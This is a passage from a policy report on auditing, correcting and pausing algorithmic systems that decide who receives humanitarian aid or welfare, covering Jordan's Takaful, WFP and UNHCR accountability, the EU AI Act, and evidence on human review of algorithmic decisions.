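| Indicators and weights | A partial description, no weights | Offices rarely recorded why they chose a method |
| Rejected applicants | Interviews, but no random sample | Outcome data from one country in seven |
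| Fresh survey sample | None | None |
| Appeal outcomes | Number of appeals, not of reversals | No figures |
| Version history | None | None |

An auditor should receive every filter and override along with the indicators and weights. In Jordan, an auditor who had only the weights would not know that the system uses the higher of two incomes, or that it assigns 220 dinars to people with no income. The auditor also needs the data that went into each score. The records that Janz and Nimeh received contained the formula's results but not all of its inputs, so they could not have recalculated everyone's score.

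Rejected applicants need the same scrutiny as recipients. To verify applicants' answers, Jordan's Fund visits households that seem eligible, but it often skips those far from the cut-off. If the registry still lists a car that a family has sold, and this pushes the family well above the cut-off, the Fund may never visit and find the mistake. An auditor should therefore sample rejected households at random from the whole list, not just from those near the cut-off.

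A fresh survey sample is the only one of the five that can produce an error rate. The survey has to measure need directly, and it should include people who never applied. To estimate exclusion error to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of this many poor households:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

If 24% of households are poor, finding 384 of them means interviewing about 1,600 households. At Lebanon's price of $25 a visit, that would cost $40,000. A detailed spending survey costs more, but even at ten times the price, the $400,000 total would be about 0.1% of what Jordan's cash programme received in 2023. War or distance can make such a survey impossible, but in a country like Jordan, the cost doesn't justify skipping it.

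Records of appeal outcomes should show how many decisions staff reversed, how long they took and which facts were wrong. The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and responded to 98% of grievances. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, which works out to more than 900 appeals each. Like the closed cases in Kenya, these responses may not have corrected anything. If half the successful appeals concerned cars that people had already sold, the Fund would know to fix the vehicle records first.

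A version history should record the date of every change to the weights, filters and cut-off. The Fund first planned to accept households with up to 123 dinars per person, then lowered the limit to 119.2, partly because money was short. A family with a score of 121 therefore lost its place although its circumstances had not changed. During 2022 the Fund also added an income cap of 100 dinars for each of the first five members of a household and 50 for each additional member. For a family of eight, the cap is about 81 dinars per person, far stricter than the published cut-off. About 10,900 households received between one and six payments in 2022 and then lost the benefit as the Fund corrected its data. Without a dated record, neither an auditor nor the families could tell whether the Fund had fixed a mistake, changed a rule or run out of money.

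## Assigning responsibility for correcting or stopping a system

When an auditor finds a fault, who has the power to fix it depends mostly on who runs the programme. A national court can order a ministry to correct its register, but it can't give the same order to WFP or UNHCR unless the UN agrees. The World Bank has a panel that investigates complaints about projects the bank finances, but the panel can't issue orders.

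Suppose a widow with three children loses her ration because the register still lists her adult son, who died last year. The formula counts him as a working-age man, so the family looks better off than it is. Everyone who hears the case agrees that the record is wrong.

### Three routes for one family

If a government runs the programme, the widow appeals to the welfare agency, whose staff can correct the record. If they refuse, she can usually go to court, where a judge can order the correction and can sometimes stop the whole system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ended the use of SyRI, which combined Dutch government databases to flag people for benefit-fraud investigations. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Campaign groups brought that case, and a widow who can't afford food would probably need one to help bring hers. Winning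 may not be enough. In Kenya's double-registration case, officials had still not cleared most of the people affected a year after the judge's deadline.

If a UN agency runs the programme, a person with a complaint rings a hotline or visits a help desk. WFP (2026) audited its operation in Chad, which assisted about 3.2 million people in 2025. The auditors tested the complaints hotline three times in February 2026, and it was out of order each time. About 37% of the previous year's complaints had come through the call centre. The office had set up two other mobile numbers, but the auditors couldn't establish how well they worked. Some complaints, including allegations of fraud, went to the wrong staff.

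The Chad office logged 2,851 cases in 2025, fewer than one for every 1,000 people it assisted. It has until the end of 2026 to repair the hotline and update its procedures. Meanwhile, it is moving refugees in the east from aid based on their status to aid based on vulnerability. The auditors found the targeting well designed, but any change like this gives more families a reason to complain.

When a development bank finances a programme, the government still makes the decisions, so the widow has the same appeal and the same courts. The World Bank also requires borrowers to set up a grievance mechanism for each project. If that fails, she can write to the Bank's Grievance Redress Service, which passes complaints to the staff who manage the loan. Those staff can press the ministry to act, but they can't edit its register.

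### Immunity and its price

Under a 1946 convention, the UN, including WFP and UNHCR, is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes, but courts have not treated this as a condition of immunity. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 a US appeals court held that it was still immune.

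Aid agencies have immunity for a good reason: they work under governments and armed movements that might use their own courts to seize a register or direct food to supporters. When the Houthis in Yemen objected to WFP's control of biometric data, a Houthi court would not have been neutral. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter in a handbook for humanitarian organisations, notes that people in emergencies may have little or no access to justice, so removing immunity would not always give them a working court.

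But immunity leaves people without an outside remedy even when the harm is large and undisputed. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) reports that a cyberattack on WFP in June 2026 exposed the names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations of people in roughly 600,000 Gaza households. A national court can't make WFP compensate those households unless the UN waives immunity. In guidance for its partners, WFP accepts that it is "accountable for any wrongdoing, action or omission affecting beneficiaries", but in practice it is accountable mainly to its own managers, its governing board and its donors.

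### What the overseers can compel

WFP's Inspector General audits the agency and investigates misconduct. The office submits its reports to the executive director, who also approves the office's annual plan, and the governing board receives a yearly summary. Auditors can get management to agree to a correction and a deadline, as they did in Chad, but they don't decide individual appeals.

Audits are also infrequent. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) estimates that, after budget cuts, high-risk parts of the agency will be audited every 3.1 years and low-risk parts every 13.7 years. Eighteen country offices had not been audited for more than ten years. The audits completed in 2025 found large backlogs of unresolved complaints and unclear responsibility for cases, particularly in countries such as Haiti, Sudan and Yemen. The Inspector General confirmed that the office was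 sufficiently independent, and in a reply WFP (2026) welcomed the finding that management had not interfered, but this independence does little for families in countries that have gone a decade without an audit.

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to investigate whether the Bank follows its own policies. Two or more people can complain if they believe a breach has harmed them or is likely to. They must first raise the problem with Bank staff. Under rules adopted in 2020, they can complain until 15 months after the loan closes. If the board approves an investigation, the two sides can first try mediation for up to 18 months.

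The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates the Bank's conduct, not the borrower's, so it is unlikely to take up an error in one family's record, such as a dead son still listed on a register. It might take up a rule that excludes a whole group if Bank staff supported the rule without considering whom it would exclude. Jordanian women whose foreign husbands and children Takaful does not count could at least try that argument.

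After the World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates a complaint, the Bank's managers propose an action plan and the board decides whether to approve it. The Panel can't award compensation or halt a project. The Bank itself can suspend payments, as it did in April 2024 for a tourism project in Tanzania after complaints of evictions and violence by park rangers. In a cash programme, suspending payments could deprive every recipient of money because of a mistake that hurt some of them.

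| Body | Can it correct the widow's record? | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals staff | Yes, if they have authority over the register | Rarely |
| National court | Yes, for a government programme | Yes, for a government programme |
| UN country director | Yes, if the agency controls the register | Yes, unless the government shares control |
| WFP's Inspector General | No, but can recommend it | No, but can recommend it |
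| Inspection Panel | No | No, but reports to the Bank's board |
| World Bank | No | Not directly, but can suspend its payments |

Shared control makes it harder to assign responsibility. In Kakuma, the government and two UN agencies jointly ran the recourse mechanism, so a family whose complaint stalled had no single official to hold responsible.

### The agencies' own rules

Under the UN's principles for the ethical use of AI, which WFP reproduces in its AI strategy for 2025 to 2027, people should be told when an algorithm informs a decision about their benefits and have access to the reasons in a form they can understand. An agency that followed these principles would help the widow by telling her that it had counted her son.

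In the same strategy, WFP acknowledges that it had not yet established its framework for governing AI and managing its risks. It had no specialised teams to check models, and it had not decided how to divide responsibilities between headquarters and country offices. This work was still under way when the Inspector General's office reviewed the strategy in 2025. WFP also issued interim AI guidance in 2025, but marked it as internal, so the people it affects can't read it.

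UNHCR (2025) requires an impact assessment when staff start planning an AI tool and promises that people will remain in command of it. Its policy assigns roles to a governance board, a high-level working group, a group of senior managers and a board that reviews technical designs. The policy does not specify which of them can switch off a tool, or where a refugee can challenge a result.

UNHCR's older data-protection rules are more useful to someone with a wrong record. Its 2022 data policy is mandatory for all its personnel and also covers companies and partners that process data on UNHCR's instructions. UNHCR's *Data Protection Guidance* includes the right to request the correction or deletion of personal data and to object to its use. People need a procedure to exercise these rights, but Human Rights Watch found that UNHCR had none in Kenya for people who wanted their records removed.

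The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works mainly in armed conflicts, adopted an AI policy in 2024. In *Trying to square the circle*, ICRC adviser Devidal (2024) begins by admitting that it is hard for a humanitarian to think clearly about AI. The ICRC has gone further than most agencies on data protection, with an independent commission that hears complaints from people whose data the ICRC holds. A guide for welfare programmes by SPIAC-B (2022), a group of agencies that coordinates social protection work, also includes a right to complain to an independent body. UN agencies could create such a body without giving up their immunity.

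Many of these rules depend on how an agency defines its system. The United Nations (2024), in rules for its Secretariat, defines automated decision-making as taking place "without review or intervention by a natural person". If a clerk approves a list of 10,000 households with one click, the agency can argue that a person reviewed it. *Responsible & ethical AI use*, from the UN migration agency (IOM), prohibits any tool from being the sole decision-maker on a person's case, which leaves the same gap. And if an agency doesn't regard its regression formula or points system as AI, it might not apply its AI rules to it.

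### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them to judge eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce or withdraw it. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can override a result or stop the system. An authority must tell people that it uses such a system in decisions about them, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers their health, safety or rights.

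These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act will not cover most aid delivered outside the EU. It applies to suppliers that put AI systems on the EU market, to organisations in the EU that use them, and to suppliers and users elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. It would cover a German ministry using AI to decide refugees' benefits in Germany, but not a Kenyan ministry using AI to rank refugees in Kenya.

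The EU AI Act can apply to a Paris charity that ranks households in Chad, because the charity is located in the EU. But the Act's benefits category covers only systems used by or for public authorities, which excludes a charity spending private donations. If a European government paid the charity to distribute the cash, a lawyer could argue that it was acting on that government's behalf, but this argument is untested. WFP also has its headquarters in the EU, in Rome, but it could invoke its immunity if a regulator tried to enforce the Act against it.

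Many aid formulas may also fall outside the Act because they don't count as AI. A points system that people write by hand does not, and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines suggest that established methods such as linear regression can fall outside the definition too. An ordinary proxy means test (PMT) might therefore be exempt while a machine-learning model like Togo's would count, even though the widow would lose her ration under either one.

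Having a human reviewer can take a system outside the UN's definition, but it doesn't exempt the system from the Act in the same way. A system listed as high-risk always keeps that status if it profiles people, and ranking households by their economic situation is profiling.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers an organisation established in the EU even when it processes data elsewhere, and it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A family in Chad that knew about the law could use that reasoning against a charity based in Paris.

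### Whether human review catches mistakes

Agencies promise human review partly because they expect people to notice what a model gets wrong. The best field evidence on this comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

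Besides seeing the score, those staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. A humanitarian worker who sees only a household number and a vulnerability category has no comparable way to spot a mistake. The hotline result therefore applies best to reviews that include an interview or a visit.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found in online experiments on bail and loan decisions that people could not judge the algorithm's accuracy and did not rely on it less when it performed badly. The participants were members of the public, so trained caseworkers might do better. In Poland, job-centre clerks could change the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. The categories may have been good, or busy clerks may have found it easier to agree.

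In three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch tax officials had used an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious. Aid workers without that experience might be more trusting. None of these studies tested humanitarian staff deciding who should receive food, so an agency that relies on human review should test its reviewers by giving them some cases with known errors.

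Review can also make a list worse. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the formula gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of correct decisions that they spoil. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Suppose the formula is wrong about 30% of households, and reviewers correct half of its mistakes but wrongly overturn 10% of its correct decisions. The error rate falls from 30% to 22%. If they overturn 25% of the correct decisions instead, it rises to 32.5%. If the formula is wrong about only 5% of households, even reviewers who overturn only 10% of correct decisions raise the error rate to 12%. As formulas improve, agencies should therefore ask reviewers to concentrate on cases with new facts, such as a death certificate, instead of rethinking every decision.

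### Chatbots, agents and aid

Staff have adopted generative AI faster than their employers have written rules for it. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories. Of these, 93% had used AI tools, but only 22% worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. The figures had barely changed by January 2026. People who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than most, so 93% may be too high.

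An aid caseworker might ask a chatbot to summarise 200 appeals and then read only the summaries. If the summary of a widow's letter leaves out her son's death and she loses her case as a result, the official record would show only that a person decided it.

UNHCR plans an assistant that would guide refugees through registration and requests for cash. It could affect who receives aid without ranking anybody, because a family that gets a wrong answer may never apply. UNHCR does not plan to automate decisions on who qualifies as a refugee, but it does use AI to look for irregularities in registration data. The stated purpose is to catch duplicates and people who misrepresent their needs. The same software could search for families whose records understate their needs, such as those with members who have died. UNHCR registers about 100,000 refugees a month, so if the software wrongly flagged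 1% of them, 1,000 people a month would come under suspicion.

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid charity, counted 20 AI projects in 2026. Its head of research and innovation argues for them in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026). She is an interested party because she leads the work and the IRC raises money for it.

None of the projects Annan describes ranks households for food or cash, but several affect who gets help. One uses satellite images to find children missing from census records so that health workers can vaccinate them. She hopes it will find 10% to 20% more children and cut the cost of reaching each child by 25%, but the pilots in Somalia had not begun when she wrote in October. Another flags malnourished children who have dropped out of treatment. Both look for people the system has missed, so a false alarm would usually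 waste a visit, whereas a false fraud alarm could deprive a family of food. An error in the satellite project could still harm children if it sent vaccinators away from them.

The controls are most detailed for the IRC's information service, Signpost. Staff tested its AI assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, and scored its answers for safety and sensitivity. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly a quarter still failed, the IRC had a person check every answer and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. That was the right decision, and publishing the failure rate makes the IRC's account easier to believe. Staff also reported working about 70% faster. If managers respond by giving each moderator more questions, they will leave moderators less time to find bad answers.

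One critic is Mukesh Kapila, a former senior UN official in Sudan. In *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (Kapila, 2026), he accepts that AI can make aid more efficient but argues that it "cannot be coded to make moral choices". He too is an interested party, because he is a veteran of the profession whose judgement he wants to protect.

Somebody has to answer for a decision to leave a family without food. People already make the main moral choices when they pick a target variable, set a cut-off or decide how much money to keep for appeals. Banning software would leave those choices in place, and village committees also make mistakes. Delegation is most dangerous when each official can say that somebody else made the choice. An agency can reduce this danger by naming the person who approved each rule.

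### Pausing a system

The person who approved a rule may be slow to suspend it. A country director can act quickly but also takes the blame for a late distribution. It would be sensible to let a second official outside the programme team, such as the head of complaints, order a pause of up to 14 days. The director could end the pause early only by giving written reasons. If a loan finances the programme, the lender could write this power into the loan agreement.

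The evidence needed to act depends on the fault. If a rule is wrong, one confirmed case is enough. After hearing from the widow, staff should search the register for other dead people whom the formula still counts, and restore those families' rations while they correct the records.

If staff suspect a problem but don't know its cause, they can visit a random sample of rejected families. Suppose earlier tests found that 20% of rejected families should have qualified. The agency visits 100 and agrees in advance to pause the system if at least 30 should have qualified. If the share is still 20%, the agency will pause by mistake about 1% of the time. If the share has risen to 35%, it will pause nearly 90% of the time. At the $25 a visit that Lebanon's agencies paid, the test would cost $2,500.

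Food aid should continue when an agency stops using a system to rank recipients. In Sana'a, food aid stopped during the World Food Programme's dispute over the register of recipients. An agency can avoid such an interruption by agreeing on a substitute method for allocating aid before it launches a new system.

The simplest substitute is the previous list. Suppose an agency has 4,000 full rations, and a new formula has replaced 600 of the 4,000 families on the old list with 600 others. If the agency suspects the formula is faulty, it can feed the families on both lists until it knows more. Each of the 4,600 families would then receive 87% of a ration, which is above WFP's 70% minimum. If the lists differ so much that sharing would push rations below that level, the agency needs a reserve of food or money. It should also keep a recent copy of the list offline, in case a cyberattack makes the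 register unusable.

An agency that uses a chatbot also needs another way to answer questions if it has to switch the chatbot off. The IRC could switch off Signpost's assistant and let its moderators answer questions themselves, though more slowly. An agency that had dismissed its moderators because a chatbot saved time would have to choose between keeping a faulty chatbot running and leaving questions unanswered.
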